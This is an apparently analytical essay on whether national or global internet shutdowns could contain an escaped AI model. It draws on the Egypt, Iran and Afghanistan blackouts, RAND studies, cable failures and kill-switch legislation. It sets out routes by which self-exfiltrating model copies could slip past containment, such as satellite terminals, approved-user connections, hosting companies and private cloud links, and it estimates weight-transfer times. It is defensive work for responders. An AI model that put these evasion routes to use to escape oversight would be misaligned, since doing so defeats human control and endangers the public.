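Egypt's government cut the country off from the internet on the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, counted 2,928 Egyptian address blocks in the global routing tables at 20:00 UTC. Over the next two hours, 236 disappeared. About 2,500 more disappeared in the 20 minutes after 22:12, and by 23:30 only 176 were left. The government also shut down most mobile phone service, according to CircleID's *Egyptian Government Shuts Down Most Internet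 and Cell Services* (2011).

One provider, Noor Group, at first kept all 83 of its routes. Cowie (2011), in *Egypt Leaves the Internet*, noted that the stock exchange was still reachable at a Noor address and wondered whether the government had spared the company so that markets could open. The 83 routes disappeared almost all at once on the evening of 31 January.

Egypt reconnected on 2 February, more than five days after the cut. More than 2,500 address blocks came back in 27 minutes.

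### Iran, November 2019

Iran's 2019 shutdown followed protests over a sudden rise in fuel prices. *Iran's nation-wide Internet blackout* (2019), a report by OONI, which collects censorship tests run by volunteers, shows that three large mobile operators lost their connections at about 14:00 UTC on 16 November. Almost all other providers followed over the next five hours. The providers went down at different times and in different ways, which suggested to OONI that each was carrying out the shutdown order separately.

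In Iran's shutdown, some operators withdrew routes and others blocked traffic. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the share of Iran's allocated address blocks visible from abroad fell from 85 percent to 55 percent over five days. Anyone watching only the routes would have thought more than half the country was still online.

Most Iranians could still use the National Information Network, a domestic network that hosts Iranian websites and services. Some banks, businesses, journalists and hosting companies kept their international access. Between 16 and 23 November, volunteers managed to run OONI's tests on 21 Iranian networks.

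Connections started to return on 21 November. IODA puts the near-complete shutdown at about four and a half days, while Georgia Tech (2026) gives a total of almost seven days.

### Afghanistan, September and October 2025

The Taliban began with internet shutdowns in individual provinces. Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (2025) reports them in as many as 15, starting in mid-September. Officials said they wanted to prevent "immoral behavior", according to Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2025). In some provinces they later reconnected government offices, consulates, banks, commercial centres and United Nations offices before everyone else.

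At 17:00 local time on 29 September, the authorities shut down Afghanistan's entire fibre-optic network. IODA's *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025) shows that internet routes and replies to network probes dropped together, with replies falling below 5 percent. Both had dipped an hour and a half earlier and begun to recover. The United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025) reports that for 48 hours people across the country had no internet and could not make mobile calls or send text messages.

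Accounts differ on whether mobile internet was cut on the first evening. Human Rights Watch says the authorities suspended it together with fibre, while the #KeepItOn coalition of human rights groups' *Taliban government must restore internet access across Afghanistan now* (2025) says mobile connections still worked that day. The coalition also notes that the Afghan broadcaster TOLO News had reported that a nationwide shutdown was imminent.

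### Iran, January to November 2026

The first sign of Iran's next shutdown, again during protests, came at 11:42 UTC on 8 January 2026, when TIC started withdrawing its IPv6 routes. Few users would have noticed, because IPv6 normally carries less than 1 percent of the data entering Iran by Kentik's measurements. The main cut began at 16:30. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) shows traffic to Cloudflare falling nearly 90 percent in half an hour and reaching effectively zero by 18:45. The next day it was below 0.01 percent of its earlier peaks, although about 98 percent of the country's IPv4 routes were still visible.

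This time the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards of approved users also stopped working. IODA cites Project Ainita, which studies Iran's internet, as reporting that the authorities seemed to have rushed the shutdown, because they had kept the domestic network and those SIM cards working in June 2025. Access to approved services through the domestic network started to return around 18 January.

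International traffic recovered further from 27 January, but only to about a quarter of its old level, and the gateway still blocked most foreign services. On 28 February, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran cut itself off again. NetBlocks put connectivity at about 4 percent of normal that day and 1 percent a day later. At the lowest point, on 18 March, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found about 3,700 Iranian machines responding to the daily scan, down from about 800,000 in early January.

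The second shutdown lasted 87 days. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic begin to rise at about 11:00 UTC on 26 May. It peaked that day at 40 percent of the year's maximum, with 91.6 percent of web requests coming from Tehran. Visible routes barely changed. A month later, Habibinia (2026) reported in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that connections were slower and filtering was heavier than before the war.

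By early September the authorities had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*. There was already a good deal of censorship before those restrictions. In November, Novak (2026) wrote in *Iran Regime’s Internet Restrictions Threaten Universities, Scientific Progress, and Young People’s Future* that restrictions were still harming teaching and research, though the site that published the article is openly hostile to the government.

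The table compares the cases. Times run from the first visible loss, because the public record rarely shows when a government gave the order.

| Case | Time to take effect | Lowest level measured | Exemptions | Other leaks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | 20 minutes for the main withdrawal, after two hours of smaller losses | 6% of address blocks visible | One provider, for four days | A few address blocks stayed reachable, some through foreign carriers | Over 5 days |
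| Iran, 2019 | About 5 hours | 55% of address blocks visible; very little traffic | Some banks, businesses, journalists and hosting companies | Tests still arrived from 21 networks | 4½ to 7 days |
| Afghanistan, 2025 | Routes and replies fell together, after a brief dip 90 minutes earlier | Under 5% of usual probe replies | Some offices and banks in the provincial cuts; none reported nationally | No figures | 48 hours |
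| Iran, January 2026 | 2 hours 15 minutes; nearly 90% in the first 30 | Under 0.01% of peak traffic | Almost none at first | Satellite terminals; universities for a few hours | 10 to 19 days, depending on what counts as the end |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | 4% of normal on the first day, 1% after 24 hours | About 1% of normal connectivity; 3,700 machines responding | Officials, loyal media, paying businesses | Satellite terminals; people sharing approved connections | 87 days |

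### Why some cuts were faster than others

How quickly a country can be cut off seems to depend less on how many networks it has than on how many connections it has to the outside world. Scans in January 2026 detected machines in 554 Iranian autonomous systems, nearly all of which became unreachable together because their traffic passed through the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). In 2019, when operators carried out the order separately, the shutdown took about five hours.

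A few large providers handled Egypt's international traffic, so the government had few companies to call, even though it had no central filter. It also controlled the building those companies depended on, the Ramses Exchange. According to Dainotti and colleagues, most if not all of Egypt's submarine cable circuits ran there, and the state telecom company used it as its main connection point.

Rehearsing shutdowns helped governments, though it didn't always make them faster. Dainotti and colleagues found signs that Libya tested packet filtering for about an hour and a half on 18 February 2011, a few hours before its first shutdown. Libya relied mainly on withdrawing routes at first, then used only filtering for its longest shutdown, in March. The Taliban practised on provinces. Iran's 2025 shutdown showed that the state-run Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) could stop most traffic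 without withdrawing routes, but in January 2026 the authorities still cut off the domestic network and their own approved users, apparently by accident.

By late February, Iran had a working list of exceptions to its shutdowns. In *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026), Madory shows that much more traffic got through in the first ten days of the second shutdown than in the first ten days of January's. With practice, officials had made the shutdown less complete but easier to sustain. The most complete shutdowns in the table were also fairly short, perhaps because officials needed banks, hospitals and their own phones to work again, but five cases are too few to be sure.

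Preparations for a shutdown can also reveal that it is coming. A model that followed the news in Afghanistan, or watched Iranian routes on 8 January, would have had some warning, and five hours is enough time to move a small model many times. But a government can hide its plans. Ugandan officials blocked the internet during the January 2026 election after denying as late as 5 January that they would (Cloudflare, 2026).

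### What still got through

Even a tiny share of a country's normal traffic can be enough to send a model abroad. Suppose a country normally sends one terabit of data a second across its border, and a shutdown stops all but 0.01 percent of it. That leaves 100 megabits a second. If a copy had that capacity to itself, it could send an 18-gigabyte model abroad in 24 minutes. In practice, it would have to share the capacity with other users, and would first need access to one of the remaining connections.

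**Approved users** were the largest measured leak. Iranian officials and state media figures had "white" SIM cards with unfiltered access, and mobile operators later sold a service called Internet Pro to selected customers. Kentik's data shows this traffic growing steadily, and by April it was orders of magnitude higher than in early January. Approved users also shared their connections, and Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* describes a government crackdown on the practice.

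Hosting companies are a particular worry because a copy is likely to be running at one. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found 1,228 machines at the company HostIran that stayed reachable through most of the two most severe weeks of the second shutdown, even though all of HostIran's traffic passed through Iran's gateways. Three cloud and hosting networks accounted for more than 60 percent of the machines still responding on 18 March, though some of those machines were probably outside Iran. For example, 98 percent of the paths to ArvanCloud, an Iranian company, led to sites abroad that the shutdown did not affect.

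Universities are harder to judge. IPinfo (2026) lists academic institutions among the networks that held up, but for most of the university machines that seemed to stay online, the gateway had forged the replies. Several universities did regain real access through the IPM gateway on 9 January, for about three and a half hours. Universities often have large computers of their own, so responders would want the same orders to apply to both gateways.

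A list of approved services designed to contain a model would have to be much stricter than Iran's. In February, Iran's list included email and the code-sharing site GitHub, both of which accept files from users. Some approved users had to prove their identity in person and register a fixed address, which would help investigators trace a suspicious transfer to someone.

**Satellite terminals** bypass the gateway. Starlink has operated in Iran without a licence for more than three years through smuggled terminals, and the International Telecommunication Union has urged Norway, which shares responsibility for registering the system, to have the service disabled in Iran. The Iranian government has jammed it in some cities. Libya may also have jammed satellite service in 2011, when traffic from a foreign satellite provider's Libyan customers collapsed along with everyone else's even though the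 provider's routes stayed up. Madory points out that no workaround could restore service to 90 million people. A model needs only one connection, but a large model would take days to upload through a home terminal.

**Mobile signals from a neighbouring country** can reach phones near the border. The measurements above mostly leave out this traffic, because a phone on a foreign network normally appears under that network's addresses. These connections would also be slow and available only in a narrow strip of land, so they would be more useful for exchanging messages than for moving a model's weights.

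### Countries with many networks and many chips

None of these precedents is comparable to shutting down the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are. The country has thousands of autonomous systems and no state-owned gateway. Cables leave from both coasts, other lines cross into Canada and Mexico, and large cloud companies run private links between their data centres in different countries. Those private links can keep running even after a provider withdraws every public route it announces.

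The government would therefore have to order many companies to act separately, as Iran did in 2019, and I expect this would take longer than five hours. The government couldn't practise quietly on a small scale for years, and many companies would probably want to check that the order was genuine and lawful before obeying. The largest carriers could stop most of the traffic quite quickly, but a model could keep using any connection they missed.

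China is better placed to do this. Dainotti and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most of China's filtering happens in networks that connect directly to foreign ones, so it already has equipment at many of those connections. Extending that filtering to nearly all traffic should be easier than building a system during an emergency.

SabaIdea, an Iranian company that runs video sites, had 15 address blocks. Five of them were also reachable through a British delivery network with servers around the world, and those five stayed partly reachable during the shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka conclude that TIC could not block them without disrupting the delivery network's other customers. This difficulty would be more common in a richer country, since many American and European companies use such services.

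### What a border cut would do to a copied model

If the cut held, a copy inside the country could no longer send its weights abroad, rent foreign servers or break into foreign systems, and it would lose contact with copies abroad. But both groups would keep running, and the copies inside could keep spreading wherever the domestic network still worked. Iran designed its domestic network to work without the rest of the internet, and that network kept working throughout the 2019 shutdown.

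Malware in Egypt gives a rough idea of how an escaped model would behave during a shutdown. Computers infected with the Conficker worm kept scanning for new victims, and some of their packets still reached a monitoring system in California because withdrawing the routes had blocked only incoming traffic. Machines in a separate botnet, which needed orders from abroad, stopped sending traffic. When the routes returned, they joined a coordinated scan that the botnet had started two days earlier. A self-contained copy of a model would act like the Conficker machines, and one that relied on a foreign server would act like the botnet.

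Shutting down the domestic network as well would cut off copies inside the country from one another. Afghanistan did this for 48 hours, and Iran for about ten days in January. Even then, copies could keep running and spreading within a single data centre.

How much a border cut achieves therefore depends on where the copies are. If they had reached only a small country with few AI chips, the cut would keep them from most of the hardware they could use to grow. If they were in the United States, it would protect other countries but leave most of the world's AI chips on the same side of the border as the copies.

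## Could the whole internet be shut down

Cutting off one country does little good if copies are already running in a dozen countries. The broadest measure is to disconnect networks from one another worldwide. In a RAND study published in November 2025, Vermeer examines whether the United States could do this.

Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considers only technical measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He therefore excludes local steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and measures that require long negotiations, though he thinks a full strategy would probably need both. He expects that governments with a plan agreed in advance would have more options.

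The study covers three ways to shut down the internet: stopping the largest carriers from routing traffic, taking down DNS, and physically disconnecting exchange points and cables.

### Stopping the largest carriers

The largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, exchange traffic with one another for free and sell connections to smaller networks. Each can reach the whole internet without paying another network. Vermeer expects that nearly all of the internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their routes at once. They could prolong the outage by ignoring other networks' withdrawals, as CenturyLink's routers did by accident in 2020.

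To cause a global outage, the Tier 1 carriers would have to withdraw their own addresses and also stop carrying their customers' traffic. *Shaping the Internet* (2018), a study of ten years of growth in exchange points, found that these carriers held only about 10 percent of the addresses announced on the internet, but reached about 99 percent directly or through their customers.

Vermeer's plan depends on three assumptions. The United States would need control of nearly all the Tier 1 networks at the same moment, although most are probably based abroad and nobody publishes a definitive list. The carriers would then have to act before monitoring systems at other networks detected the change and began to reverse or filter it. The third assumption, which Vermeer doubts most, is that the AI would be unable to set up fast routes through smaller networks.

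Measurements of how networks connect support his doubt. In *Cloud Provider Connectivity in the Flat Internet*, Arnold, He and colleagues (2020) estimated how much of the internet Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft could each reach without the Tier 1 networks or the next tier of large carriers. They traced routes from 49 virtual machines inside the companies' clouds and added the links they found to a map based on public BGP data. Each company could reach at least 76 percent of all networks without those carriers.

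Smaller networks have also built many direct links. *Unpacking a flattened Internet* (Arnold, 2020) counted 8,374 networks that could each reach at least 1,000 others without going through the large carriers. By comparison, 51 networks had at least 1,000 other networks as direct or indirect customers.

These figures count networks, not traffic, and the direct links might not have enough capacity to replace the carriers. Cloud companies also don't normally carry traffic between two outside networks, so two home internet providers might both reach Google but lose contact with each other. That would hinder small copies on home computers more than large ones, which need the kind of hardware that cloud companies rent out.

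All four cloud companies are American, so the US government could try to order them to close their links as well. It would need their help to find those links. The public data showed only 818 networks connected to Google, and the traces raised the total to 7,757.

### Taking down the name system

When someone looks up example.org, a DNS server first has to find out which servers handle names ending in .org. The root servers provide that information. There are nominally 13 of them, but nearly 2,000 machines around the world share the work. Twelve organisations operate them, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks gaining control of the root servers may be easier than gaining control of the Tier 1 networks.

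The effect would be slow, because DNS servers store the answers they receive and reuse them until they expire. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day, and some administrators keep their own copy of the root file. At the pace of the Palisade chain, a model could make 26 hops in that time. Software that already has numerical addresses would not need DNS.

Shutting down DNS might hinder responders more than the model. Antivirus programs and automatic updates usually find their servers by name, so a scan for the fingerprint of the model's weights could stop working.

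### Using the internet's master keys

A government that controlled the cryptographic keys networks use to check routes and names might not have to deal with each carrier separately. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017) examines how an attacker could use such keys to disconnect another country. It notes that governments had so far used kill switches only on their own countries.

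Five regional internet registries head the hierarchy of keys for routing. They certify who holds which addresses, and the signed records that limited the Telegram leak in 2026 depend on those certificates. Another protocol, BGPsec, would have every network along a path sign the route announcement. If a registry revoked a network's certificate, all networks enforcing BGPsec would reject its routes. DNS has a similar system, DNSSEC, whose chain of trust starts from a single root key.

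The analysis assumes that every network uses these protocols and can't fall back on the older versions. That was far from true in 2017, when resolvers checked signatures on about 13 percent of DNS queries and about 6 percent of IPv4 address blocks had a signed routing record. By May 2024, signed records covered more than half of IPv4 routes. But networks normally accept a route that has no record, so revoking the records would disconnect very little.

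BGPsec could have a much larger effect, but hardly anyone uses it. Vermeer cites a 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security initiative, in which only 15 percent had reviewed or tested an early version.

Rothenberger and colleagues estimate that recovering from a compromised key could take up to 48 hours, and possibly longer for the DNS root key. They warn that such a slow recovery could make an attack devastating. For a responder, the estimate also suggests how soon operators who opposed the shutdown might undo it. Operators could recover faster by turning off the signature checks, which the analysis doesn't consider.

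The paper recommends that new security systems avoid central authorities so that no one can use them as a kill switch. That would make the internet safer from hostile governments, but would also remove one of the few ways to shut down much of it from a small number of places.

### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Physical disconnection would stop traffic however capable the software was, but Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect everything in any useful time. Disconnecting the exchange points alone would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree. The submarine cables, private links and satellites would still have to be cut off.

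Vermeer is more optimistic about a partial shutdown. A few exchange points, in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. He estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of submarine cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Some regions might lose all contact with the rest of the world, but other routes would remain.

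This estimate relies partly on a 2016 figure, cited by Vermeer, that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. The figure deserves caution because it is ten years old and much traffic now travels only a short distance. Streaming companies, for example, put servers inside home internet providers' networks, so a film may never cross an exchange point.

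Large exchange points also have equipment in several buildings, and many of the networks that meet there have separate private links. Arnold and colleagues reported in 2020 that cloud companies owned or leased about half of the world's undersea cable capacity. More private cables have followed, and in 2025 Meta announced one more than 50,000 kilometres long. These cables make disabling public exchange points less useful. But a few companies now control a large share of the capacity, so a government that could give them orders would have fewer companies to contact.

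Satellites have also become a larger gap. Many Starlink satellites pass data to each other by laser, so traffic can cross an ocean without a cable. A SpaceX engineer said in early 2024 that the lasers carried 42 petabytes a day, equivalent to about 8,400 copies of a five-terabyte model, although a single home terminal could upload only a tiny fraction of that. SpaceX runs the whole system and could switch it off far more easily than hundreds of cable owners could disconnect their cables. The United States has no such control over the satellite networks China is building.

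### What happened when several cables broke

Accidents and suspected sabotage give some idea of how much traffic finds another way when several cables fail together.

In February 2024, damage to several cables in the Red Sea disrupted one of the main routes between Europe and Asia. HGC Global Communications, a Hong Kong carrier, estimated that the damage affected a quarter of the traffic in the region. Carriers rerouted much of that traffic through the remaining cables or over longer routes.

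West Africa fared much worse on 14 March 2024, when four cables failed off the coast of Côte d'Ivoire. NetBlocks measured connectivity in Côte d'Ivoire at about 4 percent of normal, close to the level on the first day of Iran's second shutdown in 2026. Connectivity in Ghana fell to about 25 percent. Other cables reached the region, but they could not immediately carry all the traffic, and full repairs took weeks.

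Two cables in the Baltic Sea failed within about a day of each other in November 2024. RIPE NCC found that some connections slowed, but it saw no clear increase in lost data. In September 2025, after cables were cut in the Red Sea, Microsoft warned cloud customers of delays on traffic through the Middle East. It had already rerouted the traffic, so the service kept running.

How much traffic gets through seems to depend mainly on how many spare routes a region has. Northern Europe had plenty, including routes over land, while Côte d'Ivoire had few. This is a problem for responders because the places with the most AI chips also tend to have the best connections. Cutting every transatlantic cable would make it much harder to send a large model from Virginia to Frankfurt, but it would not affect a transfer from Virginia to Texas.

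Carriers in all four cases were trying to restore service, but in a shutdown they might be ordered not to. The cuts also involved a handful of cables at most, so they are weak evidence of what losing fifty would do. A responder would do better to disconnect cables at their landing stations than to damage them at sea, because a repair ship may need weeks to restore a broken cable.

### Removing the best-connected networks

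Network scientists have simulated much larger losses. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) tested the effect of removing some of the 6,209 autonomous systems on a map of the internet. Removing 2.5 percent at random did not change the average number of steps between the rest. Removing the best-connected 2.5 percent, about 155 networks, more than tripled that average. The map broke into isolated pieces when the best-connected 3 percent or so were removed.

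This result became known as the internet's "Achilles' heel", and engineers disputed it. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, pointed out that a router can handle only a limited amount of traffic, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. The routers with the most links are therefore at the edge, where they serve many customers, and losing one affects only those customers. The fast routers in the core have few links each, and traffic has plenty of other routes around them.

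They compared two model networks with the same number of routers and the same distribution of links. One depended on a few central hubs, and the other followed the design of a real American academic network. The realistic network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic. Even after losing a substantial number of its routers, it could carry more traffic than the undamaged hub network.

Doyle and colleagues removed single routers, while Albert and colleagues removed whole autonomous systems, which is closer to what would happen if a government ordered a company to disconnect. Albert's older study is therefore more relevant to a shutdown, despite the engineers' criticism. But reaching its 3 percent threshold today would mean removing more than 2,000 networks, far more than the small group of Tier 1 carriers.

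The real threshold is probably higher, because maps based on public routing data leave out many direct links. *Improvement of the robustness on geographical networks by adding shortcuts* describes a simulation in which extra links let a map of autonomous systems survive about twice as many targeted removals. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* reports simulated attacks on three maps of the real internet, in which the failure of some networks could overload others. The number of links each network had did not alone predict how well a map would hold up. Responders who shut down the best-connected networks first might therefore choose the wrong ones.

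Doyle and colleagues also describe how equipment that stays on and misuses trusted protocols can disrupt the internet more than equipment that disappears, because other equipment can route around a loss. CenturyLink's filtering rule, which started with one faulty announcement, did more damage than a few broken cables usually do. This supports Vermeer's view that BGP is a more promising target than exchange points. However, a shutdown through BGP would also be harder to control, since the engineers carrying it out would depend on the same protocols.

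### Whether a partial shutdown would help

The United States therefore seems unable to shut down the whole internet on its own, though it might be able to disrupt it severely. Vermeer doubts that even a successful shutdown would defeat a highly capable AI, which might find other paths or communicate without the protocols that people use. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's study before publication, replies that a partial shutdown could still cause disruption, but he concedes that copies of the AI would probably keep spreading around the world.

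They disagree more about whether a shutdown would be worth doing than about what it would do. Vermeer also expects that disabling the main exchange points and cables would seriously impede an AI's spread. The important question is how much a shutdown would slow the spread, which depends on the size of the model.

*Graph Metrics for Internet Robustness* (2021), a survey of ways to measure a network's resilience, distinguishes a network's ability to stay connected from its ability to carry traffic without overload. A partial shutdown would damage the second ability much more. If congestion cut the usable speed between two data centres from ten gigabits a second to 100 megabits, transferring a five-terabyte model would take days instead of about an hour, but an 18-gigabyte model would still arrive in under half an hour.

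Slowing down a capable system that has escaped would be most valuable during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", a short period before the system has spread widely or secured backup hardware. But if there were only a few copies, in data centres that could be identified, responders could switch off those machines or withdraw the hosting companies' routes. That would do far less damage to everyone else than shutting down the whole internet.

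A partial global shutdown makes the most sense when a large model has already spread to many countries and some of their governments or hosting companies refuse to act. Even then, the delay would help only if responders could use the extra days to find the copies. If the model is small and runs on home computers, a shutdown would probably harm the public more than it would hinder the model.

### Removing the copies afterwards

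A global shutdown would leave the model's copies in place and block most of the tools that could delete them. Botnet removal commands, antivirus scans and automatic updates all travel over the internet, as do the records of which machines have contacted one another. Responders would want to collect those records and send out their scanning tools before the shutdown, but the copies could keep spreading during that preparation.

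Vermeer considers two other options that might destroy the copies. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he warns that buildings might shield the machines and that other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. The other option is an AI built to find and delete the rogue copies, which remains speculative. Such an AI could itself escape control, and it would need working networks to reach its targets.

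Without the internet, engineers would have to check data centres in person and coordinate by radio, courier or whatever private lines still worked. Home computers would be even harder to check, because someone would have to visit each one. The FBI took more than four months to remove the PlugX malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks, even though it could do so remotely.

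## Who can order a shutdown, and what it costs

Vermeer studied what the United States could do technically. Whether anyone could lawfully order a shutdown depends on the country and, in the United States, also on whether the traffic travels by wire or by radio.

### The American president's powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communication facilities. For mobile networks and anything else that transmits by radio, the president must first proclaim a war, the threat of one, a disaster or some other "national emergency". For wires, which carry most internet traffic, the U.S. Code requires a proclamation of war or a threat of war. That power ends six months after the war or threat does, or earlier if Congress sets a date. To use it, the president needs a national security interest as well as the proclamation, though Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim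 a national security threat* describes that interest as the only requirement.

This requirement is still easy to meet. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) notes that the act doesn't define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would constrain a president. Jessica Rosenworcel of the Federal Communications Commission, quoted in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*, said the president doesn't have to notify Congress in advance. An escaped model might count as a threat of war if it were attacking power stations or if a foreign government had released it. The argument would be weaker if the copies had done nothing yet except spread, which is when a shutdown would help most.

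No president has used section 706 directly on the internet. Woodrow Wilson used an earlier law to put radio stations under the Navy in the First World War (Opderbeck, 2013, *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*), and Congress extended the power to wire communications in 1942. A Senate committee concluded in 2010 that the president could "shut a network down", according to *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office. A president could sign a proclamation within minutes, but these precedents don't show how long thousands of autonomous systems (independently run networks) would take to comply.

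A separate procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303, covers shutdowns of mobile networks in an area as small as a tunnel or as large as a city. Officials wrote it after the 2005 London bombings, when authorities in New York switched off mobile service in several road tunnels. A state's homeland security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) requests the shutdown. A federal coordination centre asks questions to check that it is necessary, then notifies the carriers. Most of the text is secret, and in 2015 a federal appeals court largely sided with the government on withholding it. The procedure was meant to stop someone setting off a bomb by phone, and it would do little about a model in a data centre.

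### Britain, India and the European Union

In Britain, section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a provider's service to protect public safety, public health or national security. The provider can object only afterwards. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows wider emergency regulations. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does.

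India has the most detailed rules of the four, because its officials order shutdowns often. Under the suspension rules it adopted in November 2024, the home secretary of the central government or of a state can suspend service in a public emergency or for public safety. If the home secretary is unavailable, a senior official can sign instead, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The government must publish each order with its reasons. An order can last at most 15 days, and a review committee must meet within five days. India could probably act fastest, since its telecom companies are already familiar with such orders.

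No EU institution can order a general shutdown, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. A shutdown across the EU would therefore take 27 national decisions. EU rules on open internet access forbid providers to block traffic, except to obey the law or protect network security. A provider could probably use the security exception to drop traffic from a server that was attacking its customers. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but this would not affect a copy that had already left the developer's servers.

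All these powers apply to companies within a government's own jurisdiction. The US government might be able to make an American cloud company switch off its servers in Frankfurt, perhaps in breach of German law, but it can't give orders to a German carrier. Gruetzemacher writes that dealing with a system entrenched around the world would require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

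### The kill-switch bills

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company also earns at least $500 million a year from them. DHS could order a shutdown after a loss of control. A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to court. Defying the order would cost up to $20 million a day.

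The orders would bind only the company that offers the model, so DHS could not use them on a hosting company with an escaped copy on its machines, or on the networks that connect those machines. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident. In that time, the number of machines infected by the Toronto worm could double nine times at its average rate.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes structured testing and models not offered to customers, while the July breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines one kind of test, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that this test's environment was no longer controlled. In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu,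 whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the end of the year.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the kill switch with the companies. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

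Before the incident, California came closer than any other state to requiring a kill switch. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it. The requirement covered only models under the developer's control, so it too left out escaped copies.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Similarly, an order to cut off only the machines that hold copies of a model could lead a provider to cut off other machines too if it couldn't tell which ones held copies.

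### What officials chose when they didn't know the attacker

RAND's exercise, called Robot Insurgency, tested how officials might use such powers. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with a total of 50 participants. About a third were current or former government officials, and the rest were researchers. Each session lasted two hours and ended with a recommendation to the president.

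In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. The second half was set a week later. By then, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled, which were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks. The United States would find it very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help.

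The same uncertainty would make section 706 harder to use. A president who blamed China could easily proclaim a threat of war, but doing so might lose the United States the cooperation it would need if the attacker turned out to be an AI.

Participants settled on measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In every session they doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machinery, and they asked for a list of what to unplug first. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruptive measures.

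The week's delay was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take in a real incident. The participants also didn't have to live with the consequences of a shutdown, which may have made drastic options easier to recommend.

### Automatic switches and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. He also distinguishes accidents, in which AI systems interact in unintended ways, from adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it.

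| Class | Disruption | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Substantial limits on networks or data centres | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing |
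| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting links between them | Shutting down power and production |

For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings leave the safe range. Circuit-breakers work because such an accident ends when the connection driving it breaks. An adversary adapts, so each step against it should stay in place until responders verify that the threat is gone. More severe steps need approval from more senior officials.

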